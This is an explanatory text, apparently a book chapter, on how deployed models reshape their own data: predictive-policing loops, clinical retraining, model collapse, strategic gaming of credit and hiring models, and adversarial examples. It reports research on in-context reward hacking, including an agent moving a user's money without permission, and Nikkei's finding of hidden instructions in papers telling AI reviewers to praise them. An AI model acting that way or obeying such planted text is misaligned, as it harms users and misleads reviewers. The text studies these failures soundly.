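In the examples so far, the operator sees every outcome, but many models also determine which outcomes are observed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank, which learns whether applicants will repay only if it lends to them.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study software that sends police patrols where it predicts crime. Their model has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day the model draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime there, the model adds a ball of that colour to the urn. Crimes in the other neighbourhood that day add no balls, because the officer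 is not there to discover them.

If crime is equally common in A and B, the share of patrols going to A settles at a random level that depends on the starting records and early luck. Every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely if the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If crime is even slightly more common in B, so that officers find it on 11% of visits there and 10% of visits to A, B receives all the patrols in the long run. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give B about 52%.

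Both results are theorems about the urn, and the second concerns the very long run. In this model, A's records grow roughly as B's records raised to the power 10/11, so B's records must increase about 2,000-fold for the ratio of B's records to A's to double. Over any realistic period, the system's starting records would matter much more than the one-point difference in crime. The loop runs faster if the system discards old records, as real systems do, because each new record then has more weight.

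The system can correct for this by discarding a larger share of the crimes discovered where the officer goes more often. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days and B on 10%, the system discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. The rate of new records is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times the crime rate in A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 times the crime rate in B, so the records reflect the difference in crime rather than in patrols. Alternatively, the system can keep every record and give it less weight the more often the police visit the area. Survey statisticians have used the same weighting since 1952 for samples in which some people are more likely to be chosen.

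Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because they enter the records no matter where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols in the example above. That is close to the correct 52.4%, but larger differences in crime between areas lead to larger errors.

The team also simulated PredPol, a commercial system, using crime records from Oakland, California, and estimates of where people there use drugs. Over 300 simulated years, its patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level. When the researchers filtered its input as described above, the shares fluctuated around the right level. The filter required no changes to the software, so a city could use it with a product whose workings it can't inspect.

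All of this assumes that officers discover crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to how many occur. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail otherwise. A simulation of Bogotá, described in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the concern is justified. Its models were trained only on crimes that victims had reported, and they predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims rarely go to the police.

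Semsar and colleagues' simulation covers 300 days in Baltimore and compares predictive policing with the older practice of sending patrols to places with many past crimes. Both methods produced feedback loops. The predictive system was fairer and more accurate on average over the period, but its bias grew faster, so the ranking might reverse later. In some versions the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier simulations of Oakland. The direction of the bias evidently depends on a city's records.

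There is much less evidence from real patrols. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which either an algorithm or human analysts chose each day's hotspots. The racial and ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. This suggests that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts did, but the analysts may have been biased too. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial also didn't examine where patrols end up after long use, which is the subject of the urn theorems.

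### Retraining a clinical model that works

A model that helps doctors prevent an illness, like the septic shock warning in the previous section, starts to look inaccurate. Retraining it can then do harm.

Suppose 40% of patients with certain features go into septic shock without early treatment and 10% do with it. Doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. The first model correctly predicts 40%, so doctors treat these patients and only 10% go into shock. A model retrained on those patients predicts 10%. Doctors stop treating them, the rate returns to 40%, and the next retraining starts the cycle again. No stable model exists because the shock rate drops abruptly from 40% to 10% when the predicted risk rises above 20%.

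Retraining on all past data instead of only the latest makes the swings in the prediction smaller but doesn't solve the problem. If every round has the same number of patients, the pooled rate falls to 20%, doctors withhold treatment for one round, and the rate rises again. The hospital leaves these patients untreated in one round out of three, whereas it would have treated them in every round if it had kept the first model. Retraining on all past data is one of the no-regret methods in Farina and Perdomo's theorem, so it still produces a stable mixture of models, whose average prediction matches the average outcome.

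In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated the problem using records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They assumed that some of a model's warnings led to care that changed the outcome, then retrained the model on the altered records. After one retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity (its ability to avoid false alarms) when set to catch 90% of deaths. Adding a second model for a different condition also caused losses, because each model changed the data the other relied on. The size of the loss depends on how often doctors follow the warnings and how well the treatment works, and the researchers had to assume both.

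Data from models in use are harder to interpret. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked two models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In the last year of the study, fewer patients seemed to be returning than it predicted. Either care had improved or the model had become miscalibrated, and the ratio of actual to predicted returns can't distinguish between these explanations.

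The other model predicted suicidal thoughts or attempts. In February 2021, the number of patients staff would have to screen to find one true case jumped from about 19 to 136. This happened because the hospital had started to use the model on a much broader group of patients, not because of feedback or decay. Among the original group, the number was still about 22. Retraining in response to the overall figure would have addressed the wrong problem.

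Davis and colleagues list as an open problem how to handle outcomes that a model has already influenced. Prediction under intervention would help in principle, but a hospital that follows its model closely will have few untreated patients to learn from.

### Training on generated text

A language model can directly produce training data for its successors, because people publish its output on the web and developers train new models on web text. Models trained this way may gradually lose parts of the original data distribution, starting with whatever is rare, a problem known as "model collapse".

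Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of human text, and each new model learns word frequencies from 1,000 words generated by the model before it. The chance that the word is missing from the first sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model trained on a sample without the word gives it a frequency of zero and never produces it, so no later model can learn it. Common words last longer, but each generation adds its own sampling errors to those it inherited. Without fresh text, all but one word will eventually disappear.

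Shumailov and colleagues made the idea of model collapse widely known in 2024 with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In one experiment, they trained each new version of a small language model on text generated by the previous version, and the later versions got worse at predicting real text. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

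Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers don't have to discard the old data. They compared models retrained only on the newest data in each round with models retrained on all the data collected so far. For linear regression, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the data are replaced. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its value after the first round. Their experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same contrast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention another team's related theorem that retraining a generative model stabilizes if generated data make up a small enough share of the training set.

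These results are compatible because they concern different ways of managing data. The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as collapse. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues prove for a simple class of models that even a small fixed share of generated data can keep the error from falling below a certain level, so collecting more of the same mixture stops helping. A developer who hopes to improve a model by scaling up would call that a failure, even though the error doesn't grow without limit.

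According to the theory as of 2026, models degrade without limit if each generation learns only from the last. They don't if enough real data remain, though they may improve more slowly than they would have on human text alone. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) adds results on retraining language models that resemble the stability theorems for prediction. In practice, language models have become far more capable since 2024 even as generated text has accumulated on the web, so unlimited degradation has not happened. This doesn't show that unfiltered generated text is harmless, because developers choose and filter their data. Much of the generated text they use on purpose has passed an outside check, such as whether a program runs or a proof is correct. Such a check adds information that the model did not supply, much as a resident's phone call does in the policing example.

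### Agents that read their own output

A loop can also form without retraining. As a language-model agent takes a series of actions, its notes, files and messages, along with their effects, return to it as input for the next step. Its parameters stay fixed, but its inputs increasingly reflect what it has already done. The basic theory of performative prediction doesn't cover this, because it assumes that the world reacts to a given model in the same way each time, producing a fixed data distribution D(θ). Extensions let the data depend on the whole history, but their theorems are about updating the model, which doesn't happen here.

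Such a loop can be useful. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once it could consult its earlier reasoning. But the loop can also preserve mistakes. If an agent introduces an error into its notes at 1% of steps, the chance that it has made at least one after 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it never rereads its notes critically, the error affects everything that follows. If it has a 20% chance of noticing and repairing the error at each later step, its notes are wrong only about 5% of the time in the long run. The agent would score 99% in both cases on a test of single steps with clean notes.

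In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Pan, Jones and colleagues had language models write posts for a social network and then revise them using feedback on which earlier posts were more engaging. Over several rounds the posts became more engaging but also more toxic, although nobody had asked for toxicity. In other experiments, agents that met an error during a task looked for a way around it. An agent without the funds to pay a bill, for example, might move money from another of the user's accounts without permission. The experiments were simulations in which other language models stood in for readers and software tools, so they show that the loop can produce such behaviour but not how often it does so in commercial use.

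A fixed set of test inputs would have missed both problems, because the harmful behaviour appeared only after the agent received the results of its earlier actions. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents with more rounds and more kinds of feedback, including unexpected errors.

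## What happens when people adapt to the model that judges them?

A lender that chooses borrowers by their credit scores gives people a reason to raise those scores. Researchers call it strategic adaptation when people change their features to get a better decision from a model. This is one way that deploying a model changes the distribution D(θ) from the previous section.

Lipton uses the example of FICO, which produces US credit scores. By its own account, FICO trains its models with logistic regression partly because people can interpret the result. The inputs include the average age of a person's accounts, their debt ratio, their late payments and the number of accounts in good standing. Borrowers can easily change some of these. A borrower who owes $3,000 on cards with a total limit of $10,000 has a debt ratio of 30%. If the bank raises the limit to $15,000, the ratio falls to 20%, although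 the borrower owes and earns the same as before. Borrowers can also apply for extra accounts. Late payments are harder to change because they have already happened.

FICO and Experian, a credit bureau, acknowledge that people can manipulate their credit scores, and they even suggest ways to improve them. Lipton concludes that gaming may make the scores less predictive, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

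### A game between lender and applicant

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe the problem as a game with two moves. First, an institution publishes a decision rule f. Then each person, who starts with features x, chooses new features x′ to maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the value of the decision they would get, and c(x, x′) is the cost of moving from x to x′. The institution wants decisions that are correct for the original features x, even though it sees only x′. In the paper's opening example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well, so it uses the number of books to decide whom to admit. Parents respond by filling an attic with books that nobody reads.

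Suppose a loan is worth 1 to any applicant, each extra point on a credit score costs the applicant 0.02, and only people whose original score is at least 600 will repay. An applicant can gain up to 50 points before the cost exceeds the value of the loan. If the lender sets the cut-off at 600, everyone who starts at 550 or above will reach it (assuming that people who would just break even make the effort), and the lender will accept applicants with original scores from 550 to 599, who won't repay.

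If the lender raises the cut-off to 650, only people who started at 600 or above can afford to reach it, so the lender again accepts exactly the right people. But applicants who started between 600 and 649 must now buy up to 50 points to get a loan they already qualified for, and those who started at 600 spend as much as the loan is worth to them.

The lender could work this out because it knew the cost of a point. For costs with a similar structure, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that gets arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. They also prove that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable for general costs, unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that finding even a locally optimal rule can be intractable, under a similar assumption. Both intractability results are for the worst case, and a single score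 with a cut-off is an easy case.

### Who pays for the higher cut-off

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure what such a rule costs the people it should accept. They define its social burden as

B(f) = E[lowest cost of getting accepted | the person is qualified]

In the loan example, suppose qualified applicants' scores are spread evenly between 600 and 800. With a cut-off of 650, a quarter of them have to pay to raise their scores, and they pay 0.5 on average, so the burden is 0.125. With a cut-off of 625, an eighth of them pay an average of 0.25, so the burden is about 0.03. The 625 cut-off still lets in unqualified people who started between 575 and 599, half the range wrongly approved at 600. It therefore removes half of the lender's mistakes with a quarter of the burden of the 650 cut-off, which removes them all.

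The trade-off between accuracy and the burden on qualified people is general. Milli and colleagues assume that making yourself look like a worse risk is no burden, while looking like a better one becomes more burdensome the further you go. People then change only as much as they need to, so any rule has the same effect as a cut-off on the probability of a good outcome, such as repaying a loan. If nobody adapted, the most accurate cut-off would be 50%. When people do adapt, lowering it only admits more people who probably won't repay, so an institution that wants to be more accurate must raise it. This makes acceptance harder for some qualified people. Much earlier work looked for the most accurate rule, which also places the highest burden on qualified people of all the rules worth considering. Milli and colleagues argue that many institutions should use a lower cut-off than that rule does.

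The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose each point gained is a burden of 0.04 for a second group of applicants, say because they have less time to manage their accounts. They will raise their scores by at most 25 points. With a cut-off of 650, the lender now rejects qualified members of this group who started between 600 and 624. A cut-off of 625 would classify the second group correctly but admit unqualified members of the first, so no single cut-off is right for both. The second group's burden exceeds the first's by about 0.03 at a cut-off of 625 and by 0.125 at 650. This fits a theorem by Milli and colleagues that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate.

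### Gaming and improvement

The game assumes that changing a feature never changes the truth about a person. That is reasonable for unread books, but the borrower with the 30% debt ratio could also have reached 20% by paying off $1,000. The model receives the same number either way, though paying off debt may well make someone a safer borrower.

The two routes produce different distribution shifts. When borrowers raise their limits, people with a ratio of 20% become riskier on average than before, which is concept shift. If borrowers who pay off debt become as safe as others with the same ratio, there is only covariate shift, and the old model stays correct.

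An institution might therefore prefer a rule that encourages improvement to one that only resists gaming. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) proves that designing such a rule requires solving a non-trivial causal inference problem. One of its examples is an employer who rewards punctuality in the hope of raising productivity. Punctual employees may produce more because they start work earlier, in which case the reward will help. Or people who like their jobs may be both more punctual and more productive, in which case the reward will improve punctuality without raising output. The employer's records could look the same in both cases, so choosing the right reward requires knowing what causes productivity, not just being able to predict it accurately.

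Institutions can either assume they know which features affect an outcome or experiment to find out. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that several methods treat publishing a rule as an experiment, but only for predicting quantities, not for making yes-or-no decisions. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) also uses people's adaptation to find out which features matter. If a lender rewards low debt ratios and borrowers' ratios fall without any change in repayment, the ratio probably wasn't what made people repay, though the lender learns this only after making the loans.

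Adaptation can even make a model more accurate without improving anyone, when the people an institution wants find it easier to adapt than the people it doesn't. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory of job-market signalling, a qualification can identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing, as long as less able workers find it too hard to be worth obtaining.

### The Kenyan experiment

Most of this work is theoretical or simulates how people would game a model. Hardt and colleagues, for example, tested their method on data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using an assumed cost for each change a spammer might make. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested a similar idea on people who had real money at stake.

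Researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones but not what they said or wrote. It imitated the "digital credit" apps popular in Kenya, which use such data to decide how much to lend. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what a model predicted about them. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings, then about $10, "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner". Other versions rewarded people for looking intelligent or skilled with technology. A survey at enrolment had measured participants' actual income and intelligence, so anyone who changed their phone use to get more money was gaming the model.

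The researchers first observed people without incentives, then paid them for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, to measure how easily each behaviour could change. For each cent of incentive, participants increased the number of texts they sent about 49 times as much as the number of people they called during working hours. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

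These differences between people make the predictions less accurate. In the researchers' model, making m extra calls costs a person (k/2)m², where k is higher for people who find it harder. If each call earns β shillings, people gain most by making β/k extra calls, which raises their payment by β²/k. If k were the same for everyone, the researchers could subtract that amount from every payment. But if β is 10, and k is 1 for one person and 5 for another, the first person's payment rises by 100 shillings and the second's by 20, although neither has become richer. Subtracting the average of 60 still leaves each payment wrong by 40. Halving β to 5 reduces this error to 10, but it also makes less use of whatever calls reveal about income.

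Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, find the same pattern in a related model. With costs of this kind, the bias from gaming is proportional to the penalty in ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks a model's weights. (Charles Goodhart is the economist behind "Goodhart's law", usually quoted as saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

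Björkegren and colleagues compared an ordinary linear model with one trained to anticipate these responses. For income, the ordinary model deducted about 0.4 cents for each text a person sent. The manipulation-aware model deducted only about 0.1 cents, because texts are easy to change, and kept most of the weight on outgoing calls. Each rule used at most three behaviours. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the models and randomly chose whether to disclose its rule. Participants who were shown the rule saw the formula in words and a calculator with sliders. In one example from the study's online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the payment started at 200 shillings, fell by 1 for every 10 texts sent and by another 1 for every 10 evening texts, and rose by 5 for every 10 calls made.

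The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in a weekly payment, measured against what the person should have received given their real characteristics. It combines all the targets.

| Model | No incentive to adapt | Secret rule | Disclosed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-aware | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

The ordinary model was slightly better on data from before anyone had a reason to adapt, which is the data an i.i.d. test would use. Disclosing its rule raised its error by 23%. Disclosing the manipulation-aware model's rule instead led to an error 9.3% above that of the undisclosed ordinary model. When both rules were disclosed, the manipulation-aware model's error was 11% lower than the ordinary model's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When the rules were secret, the difference was small enough that it could have been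 due to chance.

The result is encouraging, but the models were weak. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. For income alone, the manipulation-aware model's advantage could easily have been due to chance. The method also needs an estimate of how hard each behaviour is to change, and few lenders could run an experiment like this one to get it. The researchers tried asking 171 people to guess this difficulty instead, but their guesses correlated only 0.30 with the measured values.

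Simpler defences each have a drawback. A lender could leave out every behaviour that is easy to change, but some of those behaviours are among the most informative. In Nairobi they included the average battery level of a person's phone. The lender could instead keep retraining on recent data, but this failed in a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how much harm gaming can do. An ordinary model's loss rose from 0.25 on its training data to about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining made the model alternate between two rules, and each did very badly whenever it was in use. The manipulation-aware model's loss was about 7 after people had adapted.

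### Secrecy and disclosure

Many companies respond to gaming by keeping their rules secret. The Kenyan results suggest that this works, at least for a while. People who didn't know the rule often guessed wrong, and about 61% of the measured changes in their behaviour went against what the rule rewarded. When people knew the rule, about three quarters of the changes went in the rewarded direction.

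Disclosure has also led to manipulation in practice. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study of Colombia by Camacho and Conover. After local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for social programmes, the value of manipulation reached 7% of the national health and social security budget.

But a secret rule can leak, and Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues describe a fraudster who studied a digital lender for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data on which loans it approved, then took $30,000 in a single day and vanished. A lender that relies on secrecy may have no warning before such a loss, because its model looks accurate until someone works out the rule.

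Secrecy can also make decisions less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies applicants who must infer the rule from examples they can find. It defines the "price of opacity" as the model's error when the rule is secret minus its error when the rule is public, and gives conditions under which this difference is positive. Under those conditions, the institution would make more accurate decisions by publishing the rule.

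In the loan example, the lender chose a cut-off of 650 because it expected qualified applicants to raise their scores to that level. Suppose the lender keeps the cut-off secret and everyone believes it is 620. Qualified applicants who started between 600 and 619 raise their scores only to 620, and those who started between 620 and 649 see no need to improve theirs. The lender rejects them all. If everyone believes the cut-off is 700 instead, the same applicants think it is out of reach, don't try, and are still rejected, while some people who started above 650 raise their scores unnecessarily.

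In Kenya the price of opacity was negative for both models, since errors were lower when the rules were secret. But conditions there favored secrecy more than lending would. Payments mostly changed smoothly, so no one lost an entire loan by guessing wrong, and participants had far less time and money at stake than a professional fraudster.

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them. Lipton adds that people can contest such decisions only if the explanations give reasons that people can show to be false. An explanation with that much detail may also help someone game the model.

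The developer and the applicant don't need the same explanation, which weakens the conflict. A lender can check its own model for inputs that applicants can easily change, or let an outside auditor do so, without publishing the weights. It can also safely disclose inputs that people can change only by becoming better borrowers. For example, telling people that late payments count against them gives them a reason to pay on time. But the lender again needs causal knowledge to identify which inputs are safe to disclose.

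Where disclosure does increase error, an institution may be able to estimate the increase beforehand. From the earlier weeks of their experiment, Björkegren and colleagues predicted that using a disclosed manipulation-aware rule would raise the error by 9.8%, close to the actual 9.3%. Their prediction for the ordinary model was much less accurate. They predicted an error of $7.78 after disclosure, but the actual error was $4.64.

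### Writing for a language model

Language models have made text almost effortless to adapt, so c(x, x′) in the notation above has fallen close to zero for such changes. A job applicant who once needed an hour to tailor a letter to an advertisement now needs a few seconds.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the effect on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, but only until language models became available. A tailored letter had worked as a signal in Spence's sense only because it took effort, and language models reduced that effort. In a simulated market where written applications lose all their value as a signal, employers hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These estimates depend on the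 economic model's assumptions.

*AI Assessment Changes Human Behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who thought an AI system would assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive or emotional than people who expected a human assessor. They acted on a belief about what AI systems reward, which might be wrong. As in the loan example, people can adapt to a secret rule by guessing what it is, and the assessor then gets a distorted picture of them even if it never rewarded the behaviour.

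Some applicants who guess what a hiring model scores highly would improve their chances. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models tend to rate CVs they wrote above equally good ones by people or other models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs, even though an applicant's choice of writing tool is very weak evidence of whether they can do the job.

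Websites face a similar incentive, because chatbots increasingly answer questions by summarising a few pages. *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (Aggarwal et al., 2024) tested ways of rewriting a page to make it more prominent in these answers. Adding quotations, statistics and references raised visibility by up to 40%, while repeating search keywords, an older tactic, did not work well. Some of these changes may improve the page, since relevant statistics can be useful to readers, but a site can add them just as easily to a page that is wrong.

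A few people give the model direct instructions instead of trying to persuade it. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding instructions hidden in white or tiny text in 17 research papers from 14 institutions. The instructions were for any AI system reviewing the paper to give it a positive review. A journal can defend against this by removing hidden text before a model reads the file, which is much easier than deciding whether an applicant's polished letter reflects real ability.

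## Why can tiny deliberate changes defeat an accurate model?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. The job applicants and websites in the previous section mostly made visible changes. An image classifier with an excellent i.i.d. test score can fail on almost all of the same pictures after nearly invisible changes. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and the best defences recover only part of the lost accuracy.

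### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made every network they studied misclassify pictures it had recognised correctly. After changes that were hard to see, a leading classifier of the time labelled varied photographs as ostriches.

Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design, and even networks trained on entirely separate pictures. This is evidence against overfitting as the explanation. A network that has memorised the quirks of its training cases may behave erratically on inputs very close to them, but those quirks shouldn't affect other networks.

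The networks were not sensitive to small changes in general. One of them read handwritten digits, with each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Deliberate changes with a typical size of 0.058 made it misread every digit in its training set. Larger random noise, with a typical size of 0.1, caused no errors on the same digits. A developer who checked this network by adding random noise would therefore have wrongly concluded that it was stable.

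### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation. Suppose a linear model computes a score from n inputs with weights of average size m, and someone changes each input by ε. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, the total shift is

shift = ε × m × n

A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and each pixel changes by 0.01, the score shifts by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1. No single change is visible, but together they could move a score from 0.5 to −0.5. In a logistic regression, that lowers the predicted probability from 62% to 38% and reverses the answer.

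Random changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and each of 10,000 pixels goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth of the deliberate shift. Four times as many pixels would quadruple the deliberate shift but only double the random one.

Deep networks aren't linear overall, but designers build them largely from linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this makes them vulnerable in the same way as linear models. In their example, a simple linear model called logistic regression misclassified 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s, but 99% after deliberate changes that left the digits readable. Logistic regression is far simpler than a deep network, so complexity can't explain its failure.

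The linear account also suggests that one altered picture fools several models because models trained on the same task learn similar weights. The researchers altered digits to fool a deep network, then tested a simple linear classifier on them. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 85% of the time. Averaging the outputs of 12 networks hardly helped, as the group still misread 91% of digits altered to fool it. However, the linear account barely explains what the small changes represent to a model, or why training gives weight to so many faint signals.

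### Real but fragile patterns

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the faint signals are patterns in ordinary photographs that people can't see but that do help to predict what a photograph shows. Training rewards a model only for accuracy, so nothing in it favours ears and tails over such patterns.

They define a useful feature f as one that agrees with the right answer on average. With y equal to +1 for one class and −1 for the other, this means

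E[y · f(x)] > 0

The feature is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change δ that the rules allow:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose both ear shape and a faint texture equal +1 on every cat and −1 on every dog. Both features then predict perfectly on an ordinary test. If an allowed change can move the ear feature by only 0.1, its worst-case value for a cat is 0.9, and it remains a good guide. If the same change can move the texture by 2.5, its worst-case value for a cat is −1.5, which points to a dog. Unlike the scanner mark in the earlier X-ray example, a texture like this may predict well at every hospital. It becomes a shortcut only when the model must also work against opponents.

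To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, ships and frogs. They trained an ordinary classifier, then altered each training picture slightly until the classifier assigned it to a different class, and relabelled the picture with that class. A photograph that any person would call a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the new training set looked mislabelled to a human. They trained a second classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

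When the new labels were picked at random, the second classifier scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. Because the labels were random, the classifier could hardly have learned this from the visible objects. It must have learned mostly from the slight alterations, and what it learned also held for real photographs.

A stricter version relabelled each class as one fixed other class, so every dog got the same wrong label. A classifier that relied on visible shapes would then get almost every ordinary photograph wrong, but the second classifier still scored 43.7%. With random relabelling, the alterations could also add faint traces of visible features for the classifier to learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% score in the random version. They can't explain the fixed-label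 result, because there the visible features point to the wrong class. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, better training on the same goal won't remove the weakness, because the model already does what its developers trained it to do. They also conclude that an explanation of a model can't be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the model relies on patterns people can't see.

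### The case that they are bugs too

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) makes the main objection. Nakkiran altered pictures so that they fooled one network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network of the same design only 0.8% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these pictures, the classifier trained on them scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs, compared with 23.7% for standard alterations. His alterations therefore exploited flaws in one network and contained almost nothing that helps to recognise real objects.

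Nakkiran also showed that overfitting can cause the weakness. He trained a network to tell black squares from white ones, a task with no fragile patterns to find, but mislabelled 10% of the squares. The network fitted those errors almost perfectly, and a change of 0.01 per pixel could then reverse nearly all its answers. When he stopped training before the network had memorised the errors, it was robust.

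Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns, not that all do. Because some do, they argued, fixing the flaws in individual models won't be enough. The failure of Nakkiran's pictures to fool other networks even fits their view that shared patterns make attacks transfer.

Crawford and colleagues have since measured how common each kind is. They compared the network under attack with four copies trained from different starting weights. If an alteration also moves the copies' outputs, it has probably changed a pattern in the data; if it barely affects them, it probably relies on a bug in the attacked network. For changes of up to 1/255 per colour value, the smallest step in a normal digital picture, about 64% of successful alterations barely affected the copies. For changes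 of up to 8/255, only 0.2% did.

Researchers still dispute how real those patterns are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used methods that learn without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, to train models on pictures built to contain only fragile patterns. In the worst case, these models reached 31% of the accuracy of models trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 79% for models trained on pictures built from robust patterns. The team concludes that fragile patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training, learning from labelled examples. But most image classifiers are trained that way, so the result narrows the 2019 claim without refuting it.

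Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a newer explanation based on the idea that a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions. One of their small test networks had to fit 100 features into 20 dimensions. Features that share dimensions interfere, so activating one also activates others slightly. This interference is normally negligible because only a few features are active at once. But an opponent can activate many features a little, and the small errors add up, much as they do across pixels in the linear account.

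In these small networks, more crowding made attacks more damaging, and training against attacks reduced the crowding. In a standard image classifier, the researchers could test only whether such training reduced crowding, and they had to measure crowding indirectly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that crowding is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. The crowding explanation may also be compatible with the 2019 account. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that a network trained against attacks drops its fragile features, and so has fewer to store. In a synthetic dataset where the researchers knew which features were fragile, the network dropped exactly those features.

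### Training against the worst case

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on altered inputs with the correct labels. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss. Adversarial training looks for

min over θ of E[max over δ in Δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

As before, θ is the model's parameters, and Δ is the set of changes the developer wants to resist. The inner part finds the most damaging allowed change to each case, and the outer part finds the model that does best against those changes.

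In a simplified case, a model can use only one of two patterns, a fragile one that gives the right answer for 95% of pictures or a robust one that does so for 85%. Ordinary training leads the model to use the fragile pattern, because its error rate is 5% instead of 15%. If an opponent can always reverse the fragile pattern but can't change the robust one, the worst-case error rate is 100% for the fragile pattern and 15% for the robust one. Adversarial training therefore leads the model to use the robust pattern, which makes it ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures.

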